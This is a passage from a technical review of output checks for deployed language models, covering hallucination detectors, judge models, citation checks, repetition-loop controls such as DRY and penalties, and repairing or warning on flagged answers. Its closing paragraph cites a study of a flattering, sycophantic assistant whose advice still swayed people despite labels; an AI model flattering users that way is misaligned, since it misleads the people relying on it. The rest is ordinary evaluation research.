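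### Mistakes the model makes every time

If the model gives the same wrong answer ten times, all ten answers fall into one group with a probability of 1. Since ln 1 is 0, the semantic entropy is 0, the same as for a well-learned fact, so no threshold can separate the two cases. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this and restrict their claims to arbitrary errors, excluding those a model has learned from bad data.

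Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, tested the method on errors that four models repeated in all 15 further attempts. Its AUROC was between 0.36 and 0.54, compared with 0.82 to 0.92 on errors that varied. Selecting errors this way almost guarantees low figures, so the more important question is how common such errors are. In one estimate, from *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026), about 12% of Llama 3 8B's fabrications on a set of general-knowledge questions were identical in all ten attempts.

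Tan and colleagues found that as models grew, errors that varied across samples became much rarer, while errors that repeated across samples stayed about as common or increased slightly. If that pattern holds, resampling will miss a growing share of the remaining errors as models get larger.

Resampling also detects fabrications less well later in an answer. In *Reliability Scales Inversely*, Chakrabarti (2026) compared the first fabrication in a series with those immediately following it. Semantic entropy was 28% to 34% lower on the later ones, although there were nearly four times as many of them. A possible reason is that the model stays consistent with what it has already written. Once it has invented an employer for someone, for example, it may easily settle on a job title.

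A second model can help catch errors because models often make different mistakes. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B repeated an error. To take advantage of this difference, Tan and colleagues trained a probe on a second model's hidden states and combined it with a probe on the first model. This raised the AUROC on repeated errors from 0.75–0.86 to 0.81–0.93.

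The paper on diversity-oriented fine-tuning suggests another approach, which is to train the assistant to vary its answers more when it is uncertain. Only operators who can train the assistant themselves can do this.

### Searching for evidence

A lookup can catch an error the model repeats, because it compares the answer with something other than the model's own output. OpenAI's Guardrails check searches documents the operator has uploaded. A judge model then decides whether those documents contradict or fail to support any factual claim in the answer, and gives a confidence score between 0 and 1. OpenAI suggests starting with a threshold of 0.7.

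OpenAI tested this on 300 statements about Microsoft, Oracle and Ford, checked against 15 of the companies' financial filings. Half of the statements were unsupported or contradicted. The default judge, GPT-4.1 mini, had an AUROC of 0.876, and GPT-5 mini had the highest, at 0.934.

The default judge's precision was 80.6% at a recall of 80%. Half of the statements were bad, so its false positive rate was about 19%. If only 2% of statements were bad, and recall and the false positive rate stayed the same, about one flag in thirteen would be correct.

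The results also depend on the search. When OpenAI enlarged the collection from 1 to 105 megabytes, mostly with less relevant financial documents, the default judge's AUROC fell from 0.914 to 0.802. The search had more chances to return a passage that resembled the claim without confirming or refuting it. Like other grounding checks, this one flags true claims that the documents don't mention. Searching the web would cover more claims, but some of the pages would be wrong or out of date.

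If the Guardrails judge returns a badly formatted reply, the filter records an error and lets the answer through.

### Checking references

Checking a reference means determining whether the cited work exists and whether it supports the claim. Software can check that the work exists by searching a catalog for the title and authors, but a judge has to read the work to determine whether it supports the claim.

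*PageRecall* (Chauhan, 2026) describes a system that uses both kinds of check. The system answers questions about research papers and cites the page, table or figure it used. Software discards any citation to a table or figure that isn't in the paper. A judge then compares each part of the answer with only the text of the cited pages.

The cited pages supported 39 of 67 answer parts. Some citations were bad because an earlier version of the system often failed to show the model the right page. In 45 such cases, the model cited nothing 14 times, a wrong page 24 times and a correct one 7 times. The wrong pages were real, so checking only that a cited page exists would not have caught these errors.

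Unsupported answers, however, were about as accurate as supported ones. Among 41 multiple-choice answers, 22 of the 25 supported ones were correct, and so were 15 of the 16 unsupported ones. The model may have learned some of the facts behind the unsupported answers in training. If the system had withheld every unsupported answer, the share of questions it answered correctly would have fallen from 90.2% to 53.7%. The sample is small, but it suggests that withholding such answers makes sense only if readers need to rely on the citations.

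### Results across different tasks

Most papers test a method on only a few kinds of question. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 detection methods on 17 datasets, including ones for summarization, math, code and tool use. The full comparison used answers from four open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters.

The table gives the AUROC of five methods on answers from Llama 3.1 8B. Stated confidence is the confidence level the model writes for its answer. Self-evaluation has the model classify its own answer as true or false, and the score comes from the probability of "False". Perplexity measures how improbable the answer's tokens were when the model generated them, so it needs no second request.

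| Method | Questions | RAG | Summaries | Math | Code | Tool use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Self-evaluation | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| SelfCheckGPT, entailment version | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.55 | 0.66 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.63 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Perplexity | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.83 |

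No method was best everywhere, and the ranking changed with the model. On RAG answers, for example, self-evaluation had an AUROC of 0.73 with Llama 3.1 8B but only 0.54 with Qwen3-14B. Some probes did better than any method in the table, but they were trained on labelled answers.

Semantic entropy did much worse than in the original paper, and was close to guessing on RAG, summaries and math. Li and colleagues used five attempts instead of ten, different models and many other kinds of task, so this is not a direct replication. Grouping by meaning probably also works less well for a page of calculations than for a one-sentence answer.

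Perplexity beat semantic entropy on everything except code, although it needs only one answer. Li and colleagues found that generating extra answers consistently took a lot of computation and was only sometimes worthwhile. An operator with access to token probabilities should therefore try perplexity before generating extra answers.

The benchmark provides limited evidence about judges for two reasons. GPT-4o-mini graded the answers as correct or incorrect, so its mistakes affect the scores. The self-evaluation results come from small models checking their own work, and a larger, separate judge could do considerably better.

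### Delay, cost and unreliable verdicts

The most practical objection to judges is that they are slow. OpenAI's lookup took a median of 7 seconds with GPT-4.1 mini and 34 seconds with GPT-5, and 5% of the GPT-5 checks took almost nine minutes or longer. LettuceDetect, by comparison, checks at least 30 answers per second.

Much of the delay comes from the text the judge writes. Turning off explanations reduced OpenAI's median delay by 40% on average without hurting detection. In the Amazon researchers' test on personal data, a small Gemma model took an estimated 0.43 seconds per text and had an F1 of 79.4%, while Qwen3.5-9B took 15.3 seconds and had 76.4%. HKU SPACE AI Hub attributes such differences more to how much a model reasons and its architecture than to its size. An operator can therefore make a judge much faster without necessarily losing accuracy, though it will still be slower than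 a small detector.

Resampling adds the most computation. With ten extra attempts, the model must generate eleven answers instead of one. If all ten differ in meaning, grouping them also takes up to 90 entailment checks, one in each direction for each of the 45 pairs. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) puts the usual overhead of such methods at 10 to 20 times the computation of a single run.

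Radharapu and colleagues tried to get a reliable confidence estimate from one run by training a probe on the judge's hidden states. On tasks with a correct answer, three general judges' stated confidence differed from their accuracy by 11 to 17 percentage points on average. The probe reduced this gap to between 3 and 8 points, using about a tenth of the computation needed to ask the judge ten times. On an easier test set, the probe's confidence estimates were too low, with gaps of 7 to 15 points, while the stated confidence was off by 3 to 5.

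Another objection is that a judge's verdict can depend on irrelevant details of the prompt. In Villuri and colleagues' experiments, Llama 3.1 8B reversed 58% of its verdicts on one collection of difficult technical questions when the order of the two responses was swapped. That test overstates the problem for an output filter, which usually judges one answer at a time, and it involved only small models. But if the filter's prompt offers "supported" and "unsupported" as options, their order could still affect the verdict.

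Chauhan found a similar bias in a much stronger model, Claude Sonnet 5, which chose the last of four options in 22 of 50 multiple-choice questions. Asking each question three times, with the options in a different order each time, and taking the majority answer raised accuracy from 84% to 92% but tripled the number of requests.

Finally, a judge may favor text in its own style, which would be especially harmful if the same model wrote the answer. Tamber and colleagues had several models judge one another's answers to check for this. Gemini 2.0 Flash found slightly fewer unsupported answers from o3-mini than from itself (29 versus 31), and o3-mini ranked Gemini first. This is some evidence against a strong preference for a model's own work, at least when the judge has a source and labelled examples to follow. The evidence is weaker for judging without a source, where using a model from a different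 company is a sensible precaution.

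## The case for stopping repetition while the text is being generated

A filter for unsupported claims or personal data can run on the complete answer, but repetition is better caught during generation. A looping model often continues until it reaches the length limit set by the operator, who then pays for thousands of useless words. A check that runs during generation can end the loop after a few copies, and changing how the model picks its next word can sometimes prevent the loop.

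### What a loop costs

Cardoso, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *DharmaOCR*, measured how much looping requests slow down a system that transcribes scanned documents. They ran three batches of pages through a 7-billion-parameter model, with up to 30 requests at once and a limit of 8,192 tokens per page. They then estimated how long each batch would have taken if every looping request had lasted as long as the average normal one.

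| Batch | Measured time | Estimate without loops | Extra time due to loops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21.7 minutes | 19.5 minutes | 11% |
| 2 | 11.2 minutes | 10.8 minutes | 4% |
| 3 | 7.3 minutes | 4.2 minutes | 74% |

Cardoso and colleagues report that removing the loops would cut the third batch's running time by 42%. The loops therefore made the batch 74% longer than it would have been without them. All the normal requests finished almost three minutes before the batch ended, and the machine spent the remaining time on loops alone. A busy service would have started new requests during those minutes, so it would probably lose less time.

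Loops can also slow down other people's requests, because a very long text takes up memory the machine needs to process several requests at once. While a loop was in progress, normal requests took 15% to 71% longer on average, depending on the batch. These figures compare different moments in the same run, so loops may not explain all of the difference.

How often loops occur depends on the model and the task. According to *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (2026), 6.8% of texts generated from minimal prompts contained this kind of repetition, with rates of 1.9% for DeepSeek's models and 10.3% for Qwen's. Chen and Wang used more ordinary requests in *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?* (2026). When they asked for tables, lists and other structured text, Qwen3-4B looped in 21% of its answers and Llama 3.1 8B in 16%. On requests for prose, the rates were 0% and 7%.

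### Why loops feed themselves

Jin Xu and colleagues found in 2022 that each time a model repeats a sentence, it becomes more likely to repeat that sentence again.

Chen and Wang extended the measurement to eleven newer open models and up to 200 copies. By the last copy, the typical odds in favor of a model continuing the loop at a given token ranged from about 400 to 1 up to more than 60 million to 1.

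The chance of another complete copy is the product of the chances of continuing the loop at each token. If a sentence has ten tokens and the model continues the loop with 99.9% probability at each one, it has a 99% chance of completing the next copy and a 61% chance of completing the next 50. At 99% per token, the chance of completing the next 50 would be less than 1%.

A common setting called top-p makes it harder for a model to escape a loop. It limits the model's choice to the most likely tokens, taken in order until their combined probability reaches a limit such as 90%. If the loop's next token has a probability of 90% or more, it is the only choice, and the model has to continue the loop. Chen and Wang call this a lock. With a top-p of 0.9, between 71% and 100% of the repeated passages they tested became locked at every token, depending on the model.

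Turning off top-p removes the lock, but the model may still loop. Qwen3-4B still looped to the length limit in 53 of 360 structured answers, compared with 59 under its default settings. Sampling more randomly helped more. It eliminated Llama 3.1 8B's loops at the limit, but the model then produced only 47% of the list items requested, compared with 66% before.

### Exact loops, near-repeats and overused phrases

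An exact loop repeats the same tokens in the same order. Wang, Zou and Min (2025), in *Solving LLM Repetition Problem in Production*, give an example from a system that documents banking software. The model was supposed to list the functions a piece of code uses, but it wrote one function's name over and over.

A near-repeat changes a detail each time. In another example from the same system, the model listed the rules for releasing a frozen account, then cycled through the same few rules, giving each copy a new number. *Rethinking Repetition Problems of LLMs in Code Generation* (2025) describes a similar fault in code, where a model writes one "elif" branch after another with different conditions. The changes can also be larger. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (2026) describes "doom looping", in which a model rephrases the same uncertain fact for thousands of tokens without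 settling it.

Overused phrases are a style problem. An assistant that begins every answer with "Great question" may annoy its users, but each answer still ends normally. A filter that checks one answer at a time can't detect the repetition, and stopping the answer wouldn't help.

### Counting and matching repeated text

The simplest detectors count repeated word sequences. If a model writes "Set a monthly budget" three times in a row, the 12 words contain nine four-word sequences, ignoring punctuation, but only four are distinct. The other five are repeats, so the repetition rate is 5/9, or 56%. A live filter can calculate this rate over only the most recent text, so that a long, normal opening doesn't hide a loop.

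Another method compares the end of the text with everything before it. If the text is a four-word phrase repeated over and over, the last four words match the first four after the second copy, and the last eight match the first eight after the third. The match grows by one word with each new word for as long as the loop continues, which helps distinguish a loop from a phrase that happens to occur twice.

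Chen and Wang use a stricter rule for counting loops. A passage of at least four tokens has to occur at least five times in a row and cover at least 60 tokens in total. If "Set a monthly budget" is four tokens long, it has to occur 15 times in a row to count as a loop. The rule would not flag a short refrain, but it would still catch a loop soon after it starts, since 60 tokens is less than 1% of the 8,192-token limit that Cardoso and colleagues used.

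Huang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *RAP*, measure repetition in characters. Their repetition detection algorithm, ReDA, works in three steps:

1. It finds runs of five or more spaces, punctuation marks or symbols, counts them as repetition and removes them.
2. It searches the remaining text for any passage of at least five characters that occurs again immediately, with nothing but spaces or punctuation in between.
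3. It adds up the length of the repeated text, leaving out the first copy of each passage. Dividing this by the length of the whole text gives the repetition ratio.

In an example from Huang and colleagues, a model answers a question about Panama's currency with "Panamanian Balboa. United States Dollar. United States Dollar......" The text has 67 characters. The second "United States Dollar" adds 20 repeated characters and the extra dots add 5, so the ratio of repeated to total characters is 25/67, or 0.373. Huang and colleagues then multiply the answer's accuracy by (1 − ratio)³, which lowers the score of this correct answer from 100% to 24.6%.

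Suppose a user asks how "Happy Birthday to You" begins, and the assistant gives the first two lines. They are identical, so the second counts as repetition and the ratio is about 0.5. Any threshold low enough to stop the answer about Panama would also stop this one.

Tables cause false alarms too. In Markdown, which chatbots often use to format answers, a row such as `|---|---|` separates a table's headings from its contents. Huang and colleagues set a minimum of five characters to avoid counting formatting, but this row has nine, and their published search pattern matches any mix of symbols. The error matters less in their work, which compares settings over many answers, than it would in a filter that blocks individual answers.

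ReDA also misses most near-repeats. It doesn't catch the numbered banking rules because a new number interrupts each match. An engineer could make the detector ignore numbers, but then it would flag a table of fees with the same wording in every row as a loop.

Some tools repair text after it is finished. *Code Copycat Conundrum* (2025) describes DeRep, which looks for repeated characters, statements and blocks in program code and deletes the extra copies. This can save a usable answer, but only after the model has used computation to generate the repeated text.

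### Warning before the loop starts

Counting repetitions can't warn of a loop before it starts, because nothing has been repeated yet. In *Detection Is Not Early Warning*, De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026) tested whether a probe on the model's hidden states could. They generated ten answers to each of 3,630 prompts with three open models and labelled the token at which each loop began. They set each detector's threshold to raise an alarm on at most 5% of the normal answers in a separate validation set.

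For Apertus and Llama, most of the probes' first alarms came before the loop started, typically 137 to 232 tokens earlier. For Mistral, most came after the loop had started. None of the six simpler detectors, which used the text, its length or the model's confidence, gave an early warning much more often than random alarms did.

The usual measures did not show these differences. Every loop in the experiment ran to the length limit, so a rule that flagged only answers reaching the limit had an almost perfect AUROC, even though it flagged them too late to save any tokens.

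Because loops are rare, a 5% false alarm rate is too high for blocking answers. If 3% of answers loop, most of the probe's alarms would be wrong even if it caught every loop. An operator could still use the alarms to trigger a milder step, such as temporarily changing the sampling settings.

### Penalties, bans and retries

The oldest controls make a model less likely to reuse tokens. A repetition penalty lowers the score of every token that has already appeared, before the model's scores become probabilities. A presence penalty subtracts a fixed amount from the score, and a frequency penalty subtracts more each time the token occurs.

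A fixed penalty often can't break an established loop. With a top-p of 0.9, a presence penalty of 1 raises the probability at which a token locks only from 90% to 96.1%, and tokens in a loop soon exceed that. In ten of Chen and Wang's eleven models, 77% to 100% of the passages stayed locked. A frequency penalty that counted the whole text eventually unlocked all of them, because it kept growing. But it also grows for words and symbols that a normal answer has to reuse, such as "the" or the bars in a table.

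The right strength for a repetition penalty varies. When Huang and colleagues raised the penalty for the small model Phi-3-mini from 1.0 (no penalty) to 1.1, the repetition ratio fell from 6.07% to almost zero, and the quality score fell by only about 1%. With a different prompt format, the same model's quality dropped sharply when the penalty went above 1.14.

A ban on repeated sequences is stricter. If the ban applies to four-token sequences, the bank's assistant can write "The monthly fee is" only once, even when a customer asks about three accounts.

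Operators can also leave token selection unchanged, stop generation when a detector finds a loop, and try again. Suppose a model writes 500 useful tokens and then starts to loop. If a detector stops it after 60 more tokens and the second attempt takes 500, the total is 1,060 tokens instead of 8,192. The second attempt needs different settings or a different model because it would otherwise probably produce the same loop, especially if the first attempt always used the most likely token. If the answer is streamed, the user will already have seen the beginning of the failed attempt.

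### DRY penalizes only the continuation of a repeat

DRY, short for "Don't Repeat Yourself", lowers a token's score only if the token would extend an exact repeat. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann proposed it in 2024, and several popular programs for running open models include it. Weidmann, Roush and colleagues published the first controlled evaluation of DRY in *Don't Repeat Yourself* (2026).

At each step, DRY looks for earlier passages that match the end of the current text and checks which token followed each one. If the longest match before a given token is *n* tokens long, and *n* is at least 2, the default settings subtract 0.8 × 1.75^(*n* − 2) from that token's score. DRY never penalizes breaker tokens, such as line breaks, colons, quotation marks and asterisks, and a match can't continue across them, which protects the formatting of lists and dialogue.

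The table shows the penalty on "budget" in repeated copies of "Set a monthly budget", assuming that each word is one token.

| Copy | All on one line: match, penalty | Each on its own line: match, penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Second | 3, 1.4 | 3, 1.4 |
| Third | 7, 13.1 | 3, 1.4 |
| Fourth | 11, 123 | 3, 1.4 |

Suppose "budget" has a probability of 99.9% and the alternatives have no penalty. Subtracting 1.4 lowers this probability only to 99.6%, while subtracting 13.1 lowers it to about 0.2%. DRY would break the loop on one line by the third copy but might never break the one on separate lines.

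Weidmann and colleagues tested DRY on 16,566 answers from three models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. They measured how often a new token extended a repeat of at least four tokens. DRY reduced this rate from 12.4% to 6.5%, a relative reduction of 47%. The rate was 12.1% with a placebo that changed the scores of random tokens as often as DRY changed scores, so the benefit came from matching repeats rather than from disturbing the model's choices.

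The controls were also tested on Llama 3 70B. MT-Bench scores conversations out of 10, MMLU consists of academic questions, and GSM8K of school math problems.

| Control | Repeat rate | MT-Bench | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.8% | 8.95 | 79.2% | 92.1% |
| Repetition penalty | 6.5% | 8.61 | 76.8% | 88.4% |
| Ban on repeated sequences | 3.5% | 8.12 | 71.4% | 81.2% |
| DRY | 4.2% | 8.97 | 79.1% | 92.0% |

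DRY had almost no effect on these benchmarks, while the ban lowered the GSM8K score by nearly 11 points. DRY penalized a format-required token at 28.4% of steps without the breakers and 1.2% with them.

However, the 47% is a reduction in all short repeated fragments, including harmless ones, not in runaway loops. The answers in the main test were also limited to 256 tokens. DRY acts directly on the quantity being measured, so some reduction was almost certain.

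Chen and Wang tested longer answers and found the weakness that the table of penalties suggests. They collected 199 loops that DRY failed to prevent, and none had more than seven tokens in a row without a breaker. Such loops are common in lists, dialogue and JSON, a data format full of colons and quotation marks.

The proposed remedy is a second penalty that ignores breakers and triples each time the same continuation again follows the same 24 tokens. In 1,800 structured answers from five models, 319 looped to the 3,000-token limit under the default settings and 150 did so with DRY. Adding the second penalty to DRY reduced the number to 0, and using it without DRY's original penalty left 1.

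Chen and Wang also found that DRY lowered accuracy by 2.5 to 14.2 points on GSM8K and MATH-500, a set of harder math problems. They attribute the drop to the way derivations constantly reuse the same expressions. Weidmann and colleagues used a much larger model, so both results may be correct, but an operator can't assume that DRY is harmless on math. Using only the second penalty restored the default accuracy.

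### Results from a banking system

Wang and colleagues compared three remedies in the system that documents banking software. A job that normally took 28 minutes took 40 to 160 minutes when the model looped, which happened in 11 of 14 runs. The model always chose the most likely token, which makes loops hard to escape.

The first remedy was beam search, which develops several candidate texts at once and chooses the one with the highest total probability. With five candidates and a setting called "early stopping", none of the 20 runs looped. Without this setting, 60% of runs still looped. Early stopping ends the search once five candidates are complete, but it doesn't detect loops. Beam search also needed about five times as much memory for the text in progress, and it doesn't suit streaming because the best candidate may change before the end.

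A presence penalty of 1.2 stopped the near-repeats in the banking rules. None of 30 test cases looped, compared with 4 and 9 of 30 in two runs without the penalty. The penalty did not stop repeated function names or repeated closing lines in diagrams.

The third remedy was to train the model on pairs of good and looping answers so that it preferred the good ones. This worked on all three types of loop and took 15 to 18 hours of processor time for each. For function names, Wang and colleagues report that looping fell from 60% to 2% on 25 test cases, although 2% of 25 is only half a case. Cardoso and colleagues used the same kind of training for document transcription and report a relative reduction in looping of up to 87.6%, from eight loops to one on their 496 test pages.

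These results support training the model to avoid repetition when the operator controls it and sees the same loops repeatedly. Operators who use another company's model usually have to rely on the settings that company offers, or on a detector that cuts off the stream.

### What evaluators should record

The loop rate is the share of answers that contain a loop, and it depends heavily on how a loop is defined. Cardoso and colleagues count an answer only if it repeats text and reaches the length limit. Chen and Wang also count loops that end by themselves. When they used their second penalty alone, 92 of the 1,800 structured answers contained a loop but only one reached the limit, so an evaluator should report both the number of answers with loops and the number that reach the limit.

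The loop rate is also a poor measure of how much output is wasted on repetition. In one of Huang and colleagues' tests, only 3.8% of the answers from Gemma 1.1 7B contained repetition, but the repeated text made up 92% of the total length. With Llama 3 70B, 30% of answers contained repetition, but it made up only 1.3% of the length. Evaluators should therefore record the share of tokens wasted in loops. For Qwen3-4B's structured answers, Chen and Wang put this share at 12.4% by default, 6.9% with DRY and 0.2% with both penalties.

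Wasted tokens are hard to count exactly because people may disagree about where a loop begins. De Negri and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 label the loops and then checked the labels by hand. The reviewers confirmed 97% to 99% of the loops but kept the labeled starting point for only 74% to 92% of the confirmed loops.

Finally, evaluators should record how much legitimate text a control cuts off or changes, using tests where repetition is correct, such as song lyrics, tables, code and exact copying. A falling repeat rate can be a bad sign on these tests. When Chen and Wang asked models to repeat a text word for word, DRY cut the success rate from over 90% to about 10%. In a separate copying test with 160 attempts per model, Qwen3-4B succeeded 126 times by default, 29 times with DRY and 76 times with the second penalty alone. Llama 3.1 8B succeeded 120, 17 and 62 times under the same conditions.

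## The case for correcting or marking text instead of blocking it

Most answers that a filter flags for unsupported claims are largely sound. *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat, 2026) examined 916 answers that a detector had flagged. Of the 6,921 claims in these answers that could be matched to human annotations, only 1,206 (17%) overlapped a passage that the annotators had marked as unsupported. Blocking the answers would have discarded nearly five sound claims for every faulty one.

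False alarms also do more harm when a filter blocks answers than when it adds a warning. In the earlier example with 200 bad answers among 10,000, the filter flagged 160 bad answers and 490 good ones. Blocking would give 490 customers a stock message instead of a correct answer, while adding a needless warning would still let them read it.

Marking answers instead of blocking them also lets the 160 bad answers reach customers, so the value of a warning depends on how people respond to it. If half of them ignore it, 80 customers rely on a bad answer. Blocking would have prevented this, but it would also have withheld 490 good answers, about six for each bad answer relied on. That makes blocking a poor choice if the errors concern a branch's opening hours, but it may be a good one if they concern the dose of a drug.

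### Masking, warning and rewriting

Masking suits personal data because the rest of a sentence often makes sense without it. AWS's *Remove PII from conversations by using sensitive information filters* lists summarizing customer-service conversations as a use for masking, and answering general questions about public documents as a use for blocking. A summary of a complaint is still useful without the customer's name, while an assistant that answers from public documents has little reason to mention personal data. Masking works less well when the reader needs to tell people apart. For example, "{NAME} agreed to refund {NAME}" doesn't show who owes the money.

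An operator can add a warning to an answer that contains unsupported claims. HaluGate, the vLLM filter that compares an answer with the data the assistant retrieved, can be set to block the answer, write a warning into its text, attach a warning in a header, or only log the problem. A header is a line of data sent with the answer that the user doesn't see. For the answer that dated the Eiffel Tower to 1950, the headers list "1950" and "500 meters" as the doubtful passages and give the severity of the error. The operator's software can then show a notice, send the answer to a human reviewer, or block only answers that contradict their source. If the software ignores the headers, the user gets the wrong date with no warning. HaluGate can also use this kind of header to mark factual answers that it couldn't check because they had no source.

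Microsoft offers rewriting as a preview feature of its grounding check. In one example, a summary of internal documents gives a company's latest product as SuperWidget v2.1, but the source gives v2.2. The service corrects the version number and returns the new text in a separate field, so the operator's software can show it, compare it with the original or ignore it. For cases like this, Microsoft recommends taking product names and version numbers directly from release notes or official documentation.

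### Three ways to repair an unsupported claim

Mulakkayala and colleagues at Leiden University compared three ways of repairing answers from RAGTruth. Their detector, a 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, flagged 916 of the 2,700 test answers. Human annotators had found unsupported text in 740 of these and none in the other 176. The detector missed another 203 answers with unsupported text, so these could not be repaired. The researchers used the best of five training runs, so a typical run would probably have made more mistakes.

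The repair worked as follows:

1. Software split the flagged answers into 7,926 claims, using fixed rules.
2. A general language model, Qwen-2.5-32B, compared each claim with the whole source. The software turned the model's probabilities for "yes" and "no" into a support score, and sent the 3,014 claims that scored below 0.5 for repair.
3. One version of the system deleted these claims. Another tried to replace each with the most similar passage of the source. The last had a smaller model rewrite the claim, and tried the source passage if the rewrite failed.
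4. Before accepting new text, the software checked it for numbers, dates and names that weren't in the source, and Qwen scored it again. If no replacement passed, the software deleted the claim.

One answer included the claim "She was arrested on March 26 and could face 15 years in prison." The source supported the prison term but not the arrest date. Deleting the claim removed both. Replacing it with the source's own sentence, "She could be sentenced to 15 years in prison", or rewriting it as "She could face 15 years in prison" removed the date and kept the prison term.

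Replacement doesn't always work well. An answer about a restaurant described its ambiance as "classy and casual, with upscale and trendy elements". The software replaced this with a sentence from the source that called the menu "too scattered and overwhelming", which didn't address the ambiance. Rewriting the description instead kept "The ambiance is classy and casual" and dropped the rest.

Even the rewriting version deleted 1,642 of the 3,014 claims sent for repair, more than half. It rewrote 913 and replaced 459 with source text.

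### What the repairs left behind

Three general language models then judged whether each answer still contained unsupported content. The table gives the share of the 916 answers that each model flagged.

| Repair | Text kept | Qwen-2.5-32B | Llama 3.1 70B | Gemma 2 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 93.6% | 91.4% | 99.2% |
| Deletion | 64.3% | 54.4% | 65.3% | 95.0% |
| Replacement with source text | about 75% | 61.9% | 69.1% | 96.4% |
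| Rewriting | 80.1% | 65.2% | 70.5% | 97.7% |

According to all three judges, deletion left the fewest faulty answers, replacement left more, and rewriting left the most. For the Llama judge, the difference between replacement and rewriting could be due to chance.

The judges' estimates of how many rewritten answers were still faulty ranged from 65% to 98%. Deletion lowered the share of faulty answers by 39 percentage points according to Qwen but only 4 according to Gemma. Qwen may underestimate the faults left after repair, since it had also chosen which claims to change. All three judges were also much stricter than the human annotators. Of the 176 answers in which the annotators found no fault, the judges called 74%, 78% and 98% faulty before any repair. The ranking is therefore much better evidence than any of the percentages.

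The system also edited 83.5% of those 176 clean answers, because Qwen had rejected many claims that the annotators accepted. Deletion removed an average of 2.7 claims from each clean answer it edited. Across all 176, deletion kept 74.6% of the text and rewriting kept 90.0%. For an operator worried about false alarms, this is the study's best argument for rewriting, because blocking would have kept none of the text. But Mulakkayala and colleagues could not determine whether the edits damaged sound answers or removed faults that the annotators had missed.

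They also warn that a repair can score well simply by deleting more text. An empty answer contains no unsupported claims, so blocking all 916 answers would have earned a perfect score. The amount of text kept doesn't measure quality either, because it gives the restaurant answer credit for its irrelevant sentence about the menu. Nobody rated whether the repaired answers were complete, readable or helpful, so the study can't show which repair users would prefer.

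### Corrections that introduce errors

A correction can replace a true statement with a false one. Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026) measured how often this happens in medical answers in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*. They had GPT-5.4 answer 160 questions about heart disease from memory. A smaller model, GPT-4.1-mini, compared each claim with passages from the European Society of Cardiology's guidelines, and GPT-5.4 rewrote the rejected claims in up to three rounds. They repeated this three times with each of four ways of searching the guidelines, which produced 1,920 final answers.

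In the first round, the checker rejected claims 606 times. A manual audit found real errors in only 284 of these cases. In another 235, the claim agreed with the guidelines. In the rest, other sources supported the claim or it followed a different version of a guideline.

Masimov and colleagues grouped repeated claims and traced what happened to each one. Of 59 claims that were wrong, 38 were corrected and another 8 were weakened into a more defensible form. But of 75 correct claims that the checker had wrongly rejected, 15 became errors. The rewriting model was told to fix claims that were already correct, so it could satisfy the checker only by changing something true or making the claim vaguer.

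At the end, 32 of the 1,920 answers (1.7%) still contained a real error that the checker rejected. Those answers contained 49 wrong claims, about one-sixth of the initial 284. Masimov and colleagues report a reduction of roughly an order of magnitude, but they compare the 284 wrong claims with the 32 wrong answers. Rewriting had introduced 17 of the 49 wrong claims (35%). These counts leave out errors that the checker accepted. The researchers estimate that about 3% of accepted claims were wrong, based on a doctor's blind review of 100 of them.

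The result still favors correction over doing nothing, since rewriting fixed more claims than it damaged. It is weaker evidence for correcting text instead of blocking it, because a doctor who receives no answer will probably look up the guideline but may not do so after receiving a wrong correction.

### Whether people act on warnings

A general warning that AI can make mistakes seems to do little. *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail* (Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu, 2026) describes a randomized trial in which 186 medical students diagnosed three ambiguous cases, then saw advice, attributed to ChatGPT, that argued for the other diagnosis. The students changed their diagnosis 15.9% of the time when the advice carried a prominent warning and 15.3% when it didn't. Because students rarely followed the advice even without a warning, the warning could not have lowered the rate much, and the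 trial was too small to rule out a moderate effect.

A filter could instead show a warning only on doubtful answers. The largest test of something similar is *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026), an experiment with 5,151 American adults. Each participant saw a screenshot of a chatbot's answer about a houseplant, a physics problem or a blood-pressure drug. Some answers were wrong. One gave the drug's usual starting dose as 500 mg twice daily instead of 100 mg. Many answers also carried a sign of high or low confidence, such as "85%" or "30%", which the researchers assigned regardless of whether the answer was right.

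Participants rated the accuracy of low-confidence answers at 3.62 out of 5, compared with 3.77 for high-confidence answers. They evidently noticed the signs but still found low-confidence answers fairly accurate. They only looked at a screenshot and made no decision based on it, so the experiment doesn't show how many would have acted on a wrong dose.

Part of the problem may be that "confidence" is unclear. Some people Warren and colleagues interviewed took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right. Others took it as the share of the answer that was right, or as a measure of how closely the answer followed its source. One person thought high confidence meant the system had already double-checked. A bank could avoid this confusion by saying what is wrong with the answer, for example with a note that its fee schedule doesn't mention the charge.

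*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviewed studies of how people respond to AI errors and similarly found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects. Providing sources and specific information about where a system tends to fail looked more promising, although few studies have tested these approaches.

Warnings may also lose their effect with repetition. *The Transparency Trap* (2026) describes how people who see the same disclaimer on every answer come to treat it as background text. Some may even read "this may be inaccurate" as a sign of honesty and trust the system more. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), even detailed labels explaining how a flattering assistant behaves changed how people saw it but did not reliably make them less susceptible to its advice.

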